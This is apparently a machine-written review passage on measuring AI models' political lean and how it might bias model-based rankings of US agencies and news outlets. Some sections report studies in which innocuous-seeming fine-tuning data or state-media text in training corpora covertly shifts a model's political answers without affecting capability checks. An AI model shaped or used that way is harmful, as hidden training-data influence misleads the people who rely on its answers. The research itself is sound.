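Asking a model to vote measures its own lean more directly. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) had 43 models vote as members of Congress on 1,221 bills and resolutions, rule as Supreme Court justices on 1,749 cases, and answer 46 policy questions as voters. The researchers then placed the models on the same scales as 1,327 real legislators, 16 justices and 60,000 survey respondents.

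Compared with legislators, most models fell between the two parties on the main left-right dimension. Compared with Supreme Court justices, all were to the left of John Roberts, a moderate conservative, and several were near the centre. Compared with voters, every model was on the Democratic side, and some were further left than the average self-identified strong Democrat.

The order of the models also changed. GLM 5 Turbo was among the most conservative models in the comparison with legislators and among the most liberal in the comparison with voters. The reverse was true of Phi 3.5 MoE, which is from the same Microsoft family as one of Wu's models. Correcting a model's agency rankings with a single number for its lean therefore makes little sense.

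Aldahoul and colleagues also found that the models' lean depends on the issue. Across all models and issues, about half of the models' positions were more liberal than the average strong Democrat's. Most models were to the left of the average strong Democrat on health care, government spending, climate and welfare, but on gun control, immigration and taxes most fell between strong Democrats and strong Republicans. Different agencies handle these issues, so if a model's own lean affected its placements, it would probably affect those of the EPA and the Department of Health and Human Services differently from that of ICE.

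The lean seems to come largely from the training that follows pre-training. For three model families, the researchers compared the instruction-tuned version with the base version, which has had only pre-training. The base versions were mostly near the centre of the voter scale, on which strong Democrats average about −3 and strong Republicans about +4. The tuned versions were 1.0 to 3.4 points further left. Wu's models are also instruction-tuned and may well share a similar lean.

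The wording of the instructions mattered less. Rewording "pretend you are a U.S. voter" or dropping the role left most answers the same, but several models refused to take positions when asked to answer "as an LLM".

### A questionnaire and a ballot give different results

Changing the type of question can move a model from the left to the centre. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, gave 66 models a Swiss election questionnaire and compared their answers with those of 184 members of the National Council, the lower house of parliament. He also had nine leading models vote on 48 real Swiss referendums held between 2021 and 2026, using the official summaries that voters receive. Gemini refused almost every time, which left eight models.

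On the questionnaire, the models agreed most with left-wing parties. The average rank correlation between how far right a party is and how much the models agreed with it was −0.77. On the referendums, the correlation was +0.34, and most models agreed most with centre and centre-right parties. A model's position on the questionnaire did not predict its position on the referendums, though eight models are too few to detect anything but a strong relationship.

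Barmettler suggests that models may support progressive principles but reject specific proposals once the trade-offs are clear. Left-wing parties recommend change more often, so a model that tends to vote no will look centrist. Grok voted yes on only 3 of the 48 proposals and Mistral on 8, and both rejected progressive and conservative proposals at similar rates. This tendency to vote no is a response habit, like preferring the first name in a pair, but it still affects the measure of ideology.

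Barmettler's results also complicate the finding about makers, because a model's country of origin did not predict its position on the Swiss questionnaire, and Chinese and Western models clustered together. Both studies may be right, since Buyl and colleagues included many people whom the Chinese government opposes or honours, while a Swiss minimum wage gives a Chinese company little reason to steer its model's answers. Barmettler also asked every question in German, which removes any differences caused by language. If the makers' incentives explain the different results, the maker's country should affect a model's description of an American agency involved in disputes with China much more than its description of the National Park Service.

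### The same questions in English, Spanish and French

Barmettler asked the models to vote on the referendums in all four Swiss national languages. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in every language on 98% of the referendums, but Mistral did so on only 50%. Mistral voted yes 17% of the time in German and 82% of the time in Romansh, a language with about 60,000 regular speakers, although it refused to answer 42% of the Romansh questions.

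In *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026) tested whether such differences are large enough to change the order of models. They gave five models the 62 statements of the Political Compass, a popular online questionnaire, four times each in English, Spanish and French. The table gives the average economic scores, where lower numbers are further left.

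| Model | English | Spanish | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | −5.65 | −3.53 | −0.87 |
| GPT-4o | −5.68 | −5.75 | −6.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | −5.71 | −5.81 | −7.43 |
| Qwen 2.5 | −6.28 | −6.28 | −5.96 |
| Mistral Large | −4.87 | −6.59 | −6.18 |

The three OpenAI models are almost identical in English but up to 6.6 points apart in French. Mistral Large is the furthest right of the five models in English and the furthest left in Spanish. Four or five of the ten pairs of models change order between English and either French or Spanish, depending on the language and on whether the scale is economic or social. Some of these reversals mean little because the models were very close together in English.

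A poor translation could produce the same pattern, so Levy Yeyati and colleagues repeated the test with new machine translations. In the first test, 13 differences between languages had not depended on a few particular statements. In the repeat, 12 of these kept their direction and remained robust, though the exact size of the differences depended on the translation.

French moved GPT-3.5 to the right and GPT-5.2 to the left, so no single correction for language would work. For agency rankings, though, the word "liberal" is likely to be a bigger problem, because the French *libéral* often refers to support for free markets. A literal translation of Wu's question could put a business-friendly agency at the "liberal" end, even if the model's assessment of every agency stayed the same.

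### Two hundred answers about economics

Fine-tuning a model on a small set of examples, as developers and their customers often do, can shift the political leaning of its answers on topics the examples don't mention. For *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) wrote 200 economics questions and had one model answer each from a right-leaning, a left-leaning and a balanced perspective. The answers were dry and academic, mentioned no parties or politicians, and passed OpenAI's moderation checks. They then fine-tuned separate copies of another model, GPT-4.1, on the three sets of answers.

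The copy trained on right-leaning answers moved right on most other topics, including criminal justice and the environment, and the copy trained on left-leaning answers moved left. The model's accuracy on a standard mathematics test changed by no more than one percentage point, so an ordinary check of its abilities would not have revealed the political shift. Putting five of the examples in the prompt instead of training on them shifted the answers in the same direction, but by much less.

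The researchers also used prompts designed to draw out extreme views, and had a model score the replies from 0 to 1. On the hard-right prompts, the average score rose from 0.09 for the original model to 0.28 for the copy trained on right-leaning economics, and to 0.65 for a copy trained on 100 answers that favoured country music. Part of the increase may be a general loss of restraint, because the right-leaning economics copy's score also rose on the hard-left prompts, from 0.11 to 0.31.

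These results concern the views a model expresses, not the positions it attributes to others, but they show that training with no obvious political purpose can make two versions of a model differ politically. A company that adjusts its model for financial advice could change the model's answers about environmental policy without noticing.

### State media in the training text

An institution can also influence a model through what it publishes. Waight, Yang and colleagues traced this process in China, where the Communist Party's Publicity Department scripts some newspaper articles, in *State media control influences large language models* (2026). They combined these articles with others from an official news app and searched for matching passages in CulturaX, a public collection of training text. About 3.1 million of the Chinese-language documents matched, or 1.64%, which is 41 times the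 number from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, the share was as high as 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who excluded those sites would still have included most of the copied text.

Commercial models had apparently also learned from state media text. When the researchers gave them the first ten words of distinctive 20-word phrases from that text, the models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases exactly.

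To test whether the text changes a model's answers, Waight and colleagues continued pre-training Llama 2 13B, an open-weight model originally trained on little Chinese text. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, almost 80% of the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's. Other state-controlled news on similar subjects had a weaker effect. The original model said that China is an autocracy when asked, but after training on 64,000 scripted articles it answered that China is a democratic country.

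This is direct evidence that an institution's own text can change what a model writes about it. The size of the effect in commercial models is less certain, because text used late in training probably has more influence, as Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* acknowledges.

The remaining studies looked for the same pattern in commercial models. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to questions about China without knowing the language of each prompt. They judged the answer from the Chinese prompt more favourable to the government 75% of the time, compared with about 50% for questions on other subjects. The researchers then tested 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of its language's speakers. In countries with less press freedom, prompting in the country's own language rather than English produced a larger shift towards answers favourable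 to its government. This is a correlation, but the Chinese experiments make state media a plausible cause. According to Good Authority, the findings held when the researchers repeated the work with newer models, including GPT-5.5, and there is no evidence that governments had tried to influence models in the past.

US agencies do not control the press, and English training text contains far more independent writing about them. Waight and colleagues expect the strongest influence where an institution produces a lot of text with consistent phrasing, in a language that is rare in the training data and used mainly in one country. The EPA meets at most the first two conditions. But an obscure agency's own website and reports may make up much of a model's training text about it. Agencies usually describe their work as technical and nonpartisan, so a model that relied on such text might place the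 Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board near the centre regardless of how outsiders see it.

### Government pressure on developers

A government can also influence models through the companies that make them. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two "unbiased AI principles", truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. In December 2025 the Office of Management and Budget told agencies to write these principles into their contracts, in a memo titled *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*. Under the second principle, developers should not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

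Wu asks for a political judgement, so an answer would presumably be allowed. But a company that wants federal contracts may find it safer to train its model to reply that agencies are nonpartisan. Such replies would count as ties and move agencies towards the middle of the ranking, even though their reputations had not changed. The memo covers only what the government buys, but keeping a separate political style for one customer costs money, so a company might make the same change for everyone.

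Companies have changed their products after political controversy before. Waight and colleagues mention that Google suspended Gemini's ability to generate images of people after users publicised historically inaccurate pictures. A change in agency scores would be harder to attribute to the memo, because a new model version usually also differs from the old one in training text and methods. A researcher could at least ask versions from before and after December 2025 about the same pairs, and count ties separately from reversals. A rise in ties across all agencies would suggest more cautious training, whereas a change in the order of a few agencies could reflect news about them.

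Neutrality is also difficult to check. Buyl and colleagues argue that what counts as neutral depends on culture and ideology, and that rules requiring neutrality are therefore open to political abuse. The memo also gives OMB some influence over how models answer, and models may be asked to place OMB itself on the political spectrum, since it is one of the agencies that executives rated in 2014.

### Which differences affect an agency ranking

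The Bradley-Terry model uses only the differences between scores, so a lean that moves every agency by the same amount cancels out. The example below starts from rounded executive survey scores, treated as if they were Bradley-Terry scores. Higher numbers are more conservative.

| Model's lean | EPA | State Department | Department of Defense | Probability that State is judged more conservative than the EPA |
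|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1.5 | −0.7 | 1.9 | 0.69 |
| Every agency moves 0.5 to the right | −1.0 | −0.2 | 2.4 | 0.69 |
| Only the EPA moves 1.0 to the right | −0.5 | −0.7 | 1.9 | 0.45 |

In the second row, the gap between the State Department and the EPA is still 0.8, so the probability does not change. In the third row, the model treats environmental protection as uncontroversial and moves the EPA towards the centre. The gap becomes −0.2, which reverses the order of the two agencies.

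A high correlation with the survey would not rule out a lean that affects only some agencies. Suppose a model matched the survey perfectly except that it placed 20 of the 123 agencies one standard deviation further to the right. If those 20 were spread evenly along the scale, the correlation would still be about 0.94.

The general leftward lean that Aldahoul and colleagues found among voters should therefore have little effect on Wu's scores, but the differences between issues could affect them. An agency's own publications could also affect the scores, since they would change only that agency's score. Differences between makers are probably a smaller concern here, because Wu's three models come from different makers and rank the agencies similarly, though all three may share a lean.

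To test whether a model's own lean affects its placements, researchers could fine-tune one copy of an open-weight model on the right-leaning economics answers and another on the left-leaning ones, then have both copies compare the same agencies. If the copies disagreed about abortion and taxes but ranked the agencies in the same order, the model's lean would probably have little effect on Wu's scores. If the EPA or ICE moved relative to the other agencies, the size of the move would indicate how much of a placement could come from the model's own politics.

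## News outlets rated by models and by professional raters

News outlets are a useful test of how models judge institutions because professional raters have assessed thousands of them individually. The company NewsGuard labels outlets reliable or unreliable based on their editorial standards, transparency and accuracy. The website Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC) rates how factual an outlet's reporting is and, separately, its political leaning from left to right. By contrast, the most complete ratings of federal agencies date from 2014 and cover only political leaning.

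A news outlet's credibility is how far readers can trust its reporting, while its leaning is its place on the political spectrum. A left-wing newspaper, for example, can be accurate or careless. Leaning corresponds to the political position attributed to an agency, but some of the largest studies of models concern credibility.

*News Credibility Assessment by LLMs and Humans* (Wenzel Neves, Jakob and Schmitt, 2026) lists MBFC's labels for 47 outlets, six of them public broadcasters. MBFC places America's PBS and NPR and Britain's BBC left of centre, and Germany's ARD, ZDF and Deutschlandfunk at the centre. It rates all six "High" for factual reporting.

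### GPT-4 on the leaning of web addresses

In an early test of political leaning, Hernandes and Corsi (2024), in *LLMs Left, right, and center*, gave GPT-4 the web addresses, but no articles, of 5,877 sources that MBFC had rated. They asked it to place each source on a seven-point scale from far left to far right, or return −1 if it couldn't. Its placements correlated with MBFC's at 0.89, and it put only one source at the opposite extreme from MBFC.

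But GPT-4 rated only 1,975 of the sources, about a third. It skipped little-known sites most often, and among equally popular sites it skipped those near the centre more often than those on the left or right. Hernandes and Corsi asked it again about 50 of the skipped sites and told it to give its reasons. It rated two and cited a lack of information for the other 48, although five of those were among the most popular quarter of all the sites.

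Skipping the centre probably raised the correlation, since sources that are far apart are easier to put in order. Among sources that MBFC placed on the left or far left, the correlation was only 0.12, so GPT-4 hardly distinguished the two groups. Its placements were 0.08 points to the left of MBFC's on a scale from −3 to 3, too little to matter for most purposes.

The refusals are still relevant to Wu's agency scores, even though much better models have since replaced GPT-4. Wu's prompt let a model answer "TIE" but didn't offer "don't know". A researcher could ask the same models to place each agency individually, let them decline, and check whether the agencies they decline to place are the ones with moderate scores.

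### Credibility ratings compared with NewsGuard's

Models' errors about credibility have a clearer political pattern. In *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (2025), Loru, Nudo and colleagues had six models classify 2,286 English-language outlets as reliable or unreliable from the text of their homepages. The models were Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and Llama 4 Maverick, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, Mistral Large 2 and DeepSeek V3. NewsGuard had rated 1,188 of the outlets reliable and 1,098 unreliable.

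The models agreed with NewsGuard on 85 to 97% of the unreliable outlets. They agreed with it less often on the reliable ones. GPT-4o mini labelled 32% of these unreliable, and Llama 4 Maverick labelled 35% unreliable. To see whether errors depended on political leaning, the researchers repeatedly drew 40 outlets from each combination of NewsGuard's reliability and leaning labels. The models mislabelled reliable outlets as unreliable more often when the outlets were right-leaning than when they were centre or left-leaning. They also tended to overestimate the reliability of the centre and left-leaning outlets.

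The model's own lean is one possible cause, since most models express left-of-centre views when asked for their opinions. Loru and colleagues think a partisan preference is unlikely. They suggest that extremist rhetoric and misinformation often occur together in training text, so a model may rate ordinary conservative journalism as unreliable because it uses some of the same vocabulary. When the models listed the words that had led them to label a homepage "unreliable", they often included "trump", "biden" and "deep state". However, the study can't separate the two explanations, because a preference and a learned association would produce the same errors.

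The raters' criteria could also explain the differences in ratings. NewsGuard considers whether an outlet corrects its mistakes and discloses its owners, which a homepage may not show. An outlet with partisan headlines could do well on those criteria, but a model given only the headlines could still rate it unreliable. The researchers deliberately didn't define "reliable" for the models, so the models may have applied a different standard.

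A third possibility is that the right-leaning outlets in the sample were closer to the cutoff for "reliable". Suppose reliability ran from 0 to 100 with a pass mark of 60, and the typical reliable outlet scored 85 on the left and 70 on the right. A model with no political lean, but with random errors that had a standard deviation of 15, would rate about 5% of the left-leaning outlets and 25% of the right-leaning ones as unreliable. Drawing 40 outlets from each group doesn't remove this difference, because "reliable" includes both outlets that barely pass and outlets that pass easily.

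MBFC's labels make this plausible. Wenzel Neves and colleagues list 27 outlets for the US. MBFC rates 9 of the 14 left-of-centre outlets "High" for factual reporting, and none of the 10 right-of-centre ones. In Loru and colleagues' study, the models' labels also matched MBFC's least often for outlets of medium credibility, 75% of which GPT-4o mini called unreliable. Most of the models' labels matched MBFC's for outlets at either extreme of credibility.

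This doesn't settle whether the raters are right about conservative American outlets or biased against them. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026), which also compares a model's credibility ratings with MBFC's, treats agreement as alignment with one contested professional standard, not as proof that the ratings are true. German outlets might be a better test, because their leaning and credibility are less closely linked. MBFC rates 4 of the 8 left-of-centre outlets and 3 of the 8 right-of-centre outlets "High". If models also underrated the reliable conservative outlets there, differences in the sample would be a much weaker explanation for the underrating.

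The prompt may also have mixed reliability with political leaning. *Decoding AI Judgment* (Loru, Nudo and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, gives the full wording, which required each reply to include a reliability rating followed by a political orientation. A model that had just written "unreliable" might have been more likely to add "right". Loru and colleagues report strong agreement with NewsGuard on leaning too, but asking the two questions in separate conversations would be safer.

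The prompt also told models to judge "solely on the contents of the webpage", but they did almost as well when the researchers repeated the test with only the web address. Gemini's F1 score, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, fell from 0.86 to 0.78, and GPT-4o mini's fell from 0.79 to 0.77. Most of the information the models needed to match NewsGuard therefore came from their training, as it must when a model places an agency by name.

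### Models agree with one another more than with experts

Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings*, also had models rate credibility from the web address alone. They began with ChatGPT and later extended the study to nine models from OpenAI, Meta and Google. Each model rated 7,523 sites from 0 to 1, or returned −1 if it had no information about the site. They compared the ratings with a list that combines six sets of expert ratings.

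On the 3,077 sites that every model rated, the models' ratings correlated with one another at 0.79 on average, but with the experts' at only 0.50. If the models had nothing in common beyond what each shared with the experts, their ratings would have correlated at about 0.25. Yang and Menczer suggest that the models summarise descriptions of outlets from similar training text. As with agencies, agreement between models is therefore weak evidence that their ratings are accurate.

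Larger models more often declined to rate a site, and smaller ones made more plain mistakes. Five of the nine models mistook aldf.com, the website of the American Lyme Disease Foundation, for the Animal Legal Defense Fund's site, an error that readers could not detect from the rating alone.

To test for political bias, the researchers used 2,683 sites whose audience's partisan leaning was known from how often registered Democrats and Republicans shared them on Twitter. They subtracted the expert rating from the model's rating for each site and compared the differences for left- and right-leaning sites. For seven of the nine models, the differences favoured left-leaning sites.

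The subtraction allows for the experts' higher average ratings of left-leaning sites, but it can make an exaggerated scale look like a political lean. Suppose experts give a typical left-leaning site 0.8 and a typical right-leaning one 0.6, and a model widens every gap by half, giving 0.85 and 0.55. The model then appears to favour the left by 0.10, although it has only exaggerated differences already present in the experts' ratings. Wenzel Neves and colleagues found that the three models they tested did spread their ratings more widely than the experts. A regression that predicted the model's rating from both the expert rating and the site's leaning would help to distinguish a political lean from an exaggerated scale.

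### Answering as a Democrat or a Republican

Yang and Menczer then added one sentence to the instructions, telling the model that it identified as a Democrat, an Independent or a Republican. All nine models favoured right-leaning sites when given the Republican identity, and eight favoured left-leaning sites when given the Democratic one. With the Independent identity, four still favoured left-leaning sites and the other five showed no significant bias. The sites were the same each time, so neither the sample nor the experts' criteria can explain why the ratings changed.

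When the models were given no role, their ratings were closest to those they gave as Independents, then to those they gave as Democrats, and furthest from those they gave as Republicans. The Independent ratings also matched the experts' ratings best. The average of the three roles' ratings matched them about as well. This is consistent with an earlier experiment with people, in which the combined ratings of both parties' supporters correlated strongly with expert ratings.

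These results concern credibility and don't show that a model given the Republican role rates outlets as Republicans would. The model could raise its ratings of conservative outlets because the instruction implies that it should. Checking this would require comparing its ratings with those of actual Republicans.

### Which people the ratings match

Wenzel Neves and colleagues compared models with each party's supporters, using separate prompts for leaning and credibility. They tested Mixtral 8x7B, gpt-oss-120b and Llama 3.3 70B, which Wu also used for agencies. The human ratings of leaning came from surveys by the company AllSides, and the credibility ratings came from YouGov's *Trust in media 2025* (2025). The table gives rank correlations for the 27 outlets on the US list.

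| | MBFC experts | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaning: Llama 3.3 70B | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Leaning: MBFC experts | – | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Credibility: Llama 3.3 70B | 0.81 | 0.36 | −0.05 | −0.24 |
| Credibility: MBFC experts | – | 0.72 | 0.77 | −0.47 |

Llama's ratings of outlets' political leaning match those of all three groups fairly well. Its credibility ratings match the experts' but hardly anyone else's. The outlets Llama rates as highly credible tend to be ones that Republicans distrust, and the same is true of the outlets MBFC's experts rate highly. Wenzel Neves and colleagues therefore argue that a model's apparent left lean may come from agreeing with experts rather than from its own politics.

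The credibility figures come from differently worded prompts. To match each survey, the researchers asked for "factual reporting" on MBFC's scale and for trustworthiness on YouGov's. Llama's ratings correlate at 0.81 with the experts', which correlate at 0.77 with Independents'. If Llama had given only one set of ratings, they would have to correlate with Independents' at 0.25 or more, but the reported figure is −0.05. Unless the published numbers contain an error, Llama must have ordered the outlets quite differently when asked about trust instead of factual reporting, so some of the gap between its agreement with experts and its agreement with the public comes from the wording.

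Republicans and Democrats may agree less about the outlets' leaning than the correlations suggest. AllSides didn't tell people which outlet the headlines and articles came from, so the survey measures how readers judged the content, not the outlet's reputation. Republicans and Democrats might disagree more if they saw the name NPR. The correlations also wouldn't show it if Republicans placed all 27 outlets one step further left than Democrats did.

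Contamination is another concern, because MBFC's ratings are public and may have been in the models' training data. The explanations that gpt-oss-120b gave for its ratings mentioned MBFC or AllSides in 1.8% of cases, compared with 0.04% for Llama and none for Mixtral. Wenzel Neves and colleagues conclude that two of the three models were trained on the expert ratings. A mention shows only that a model can name the rater, not that it has memorised the ratings, and a model could use memorised ratings without mentioning them.

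Ordinary readers may differ from professional raters even without partisan disagreement. Loru and colleagues asked 50 people in Italy to assess Italian outlets by a fixed procedure, and had Gemini 2.0 Flash follow the same steps. On the 27 outlets that both assessed, the people's judgements had almost no relation to NewsGuard's, and Gemini rated as unreliable 77% of the outlets that the people considered reliable. Both usually ranked factual accuracy as the most important criterion. But Gemini also gave a lot of weight to whether a site discloses its owners, as professional fact-checkers do, while the people paid more attention to manipulative language and writing quality. The experiment was small, but it suggests that models judge credibility more like professional raters than like the public.

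### Simulated survey respondents

If a model can answer as a Republican, a researcher might hope to replace an opinion survey with simulated people. Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, using feelings towards social and political groups rather than ratings of credibility or leaning. They gave ChatGPT details such as the age, income, party and ideology of 7,530 real respondents to the 2016 and 2020 American National Election Study. ChatGPT then answered as each person 30 times, rating groups such as Democrats, Christians and immigrants from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

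The average ratings were close to those of the real respondents, but the simulated answers varied less. The researchers then ran regressions of people's feelings on their characteristics. Of the coefficients from the simulated data, 48% differed significantly from those in the real data, and about a third of the ones that differed had the opposite sign. A researcher using the simulated answers could estimate the public's average feeling towards immigrants fairly accurately but be wrong about whether older people feel warmer or colder than younger ones.

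Small changes in the prompt altered the distribution of answers. The same prompt also gave significantly different results in July 2023 than in April, after OpenAI updated the model. The researchers could use the earlier version only until September, so nobody can now repeat the original run, and Napolio's agency scores have the same problem.

Later work has not settled how useful simulated respondents are. Morris and Leff, in *Synthetic Sampling Report IV*, gave questions submitted by other researchers to 2,000 US adults and to a matched simulated sample, and found that the simulation failed to reproduce people's response patterns on both political and non-political questions. Verasight, which published the report, is a survey company with a commercial interest in that result. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) argues that simulations are already good enough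 for pilot and exploratory studies. Under either view, a researcher can try out a survey of agencies on a model before paying for a real one, but simulated answers alone are poor evidence of how far the parties disagree.

### One score for a divided public

Partisans can disagree widely about the same public institution. YouGov's *Trust in media 2026* (2026) reports that net trust in PBS, the share of people who trust it minus the share who don't, is 78 percentage points higher among Democrats than among Republicans. For NPR the gap is 70 points. Averaging the two parties' views would put both broadcasters somewhere in the middle, where few people in either party would place them.

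Those figures measure trust. The parties may disagree less about leaning, since supporters of both could call NPR liberal. They probably also agree roughly on whether most agencies are liberal, so a single ideology score may be adequate for those agencies. The FBI is a likely exception, since its standing with the two parties has reversed more than once since 2014.

The Bradley-Terry model that Wu used can't represent a split in which the two parties rank agencies in opposite orders. Suppose 90% of Democrats but only 10% of Republicans consider the FBI more conservative than the National Weather Service. With equal numbers from each party, the pooled answers are even and the gap between the two agencies is ln(0.5/0.5), or zero. The agencies would look equally moderate, although most people in both parties see a clear difference between them. Separate scores for each party would put the FBI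 2.20 units to the right of the weather service for Democrats and 2.20 units to the left for Republicans.

A model is unlikely to reproduce that even split, because it doesn't sample the public. If its training text supports one party's view slightly more often, the model may give that answer nearly every time, which would make one side's view look like general agreement in the score. Repeating the question wouldn't reveal the disagreement, and other models trained on similar text would probably give the same answer.

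Researchers could instead ask the model how each party perceives an agency and publish two scores. For the Republican score, they could tell the model that it is a Republican, as Yang and Menczer did, or ask it which agency most Republicans would call more liberal. The two methods might give different results. Neither would capture disagreement within a party, and both would need to be checked against real people's answers. A small survey could cover the agencies on which the model's two scores differ most, along with a few on which they agree.

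The 2014 survey might provide a cheaper first check. Career executives have also reported their own ideology, and if those reports can be linked to the individual ratings, a researcher could compare how liberal and conservative executives placed the same agency. Most agencies have only a few dozen ratings, too few to detect small differences, but a split as wide as the one over PBS should be visible. The researcher could then check whether a model's Democratic and Republican scores differ for the same agencies.
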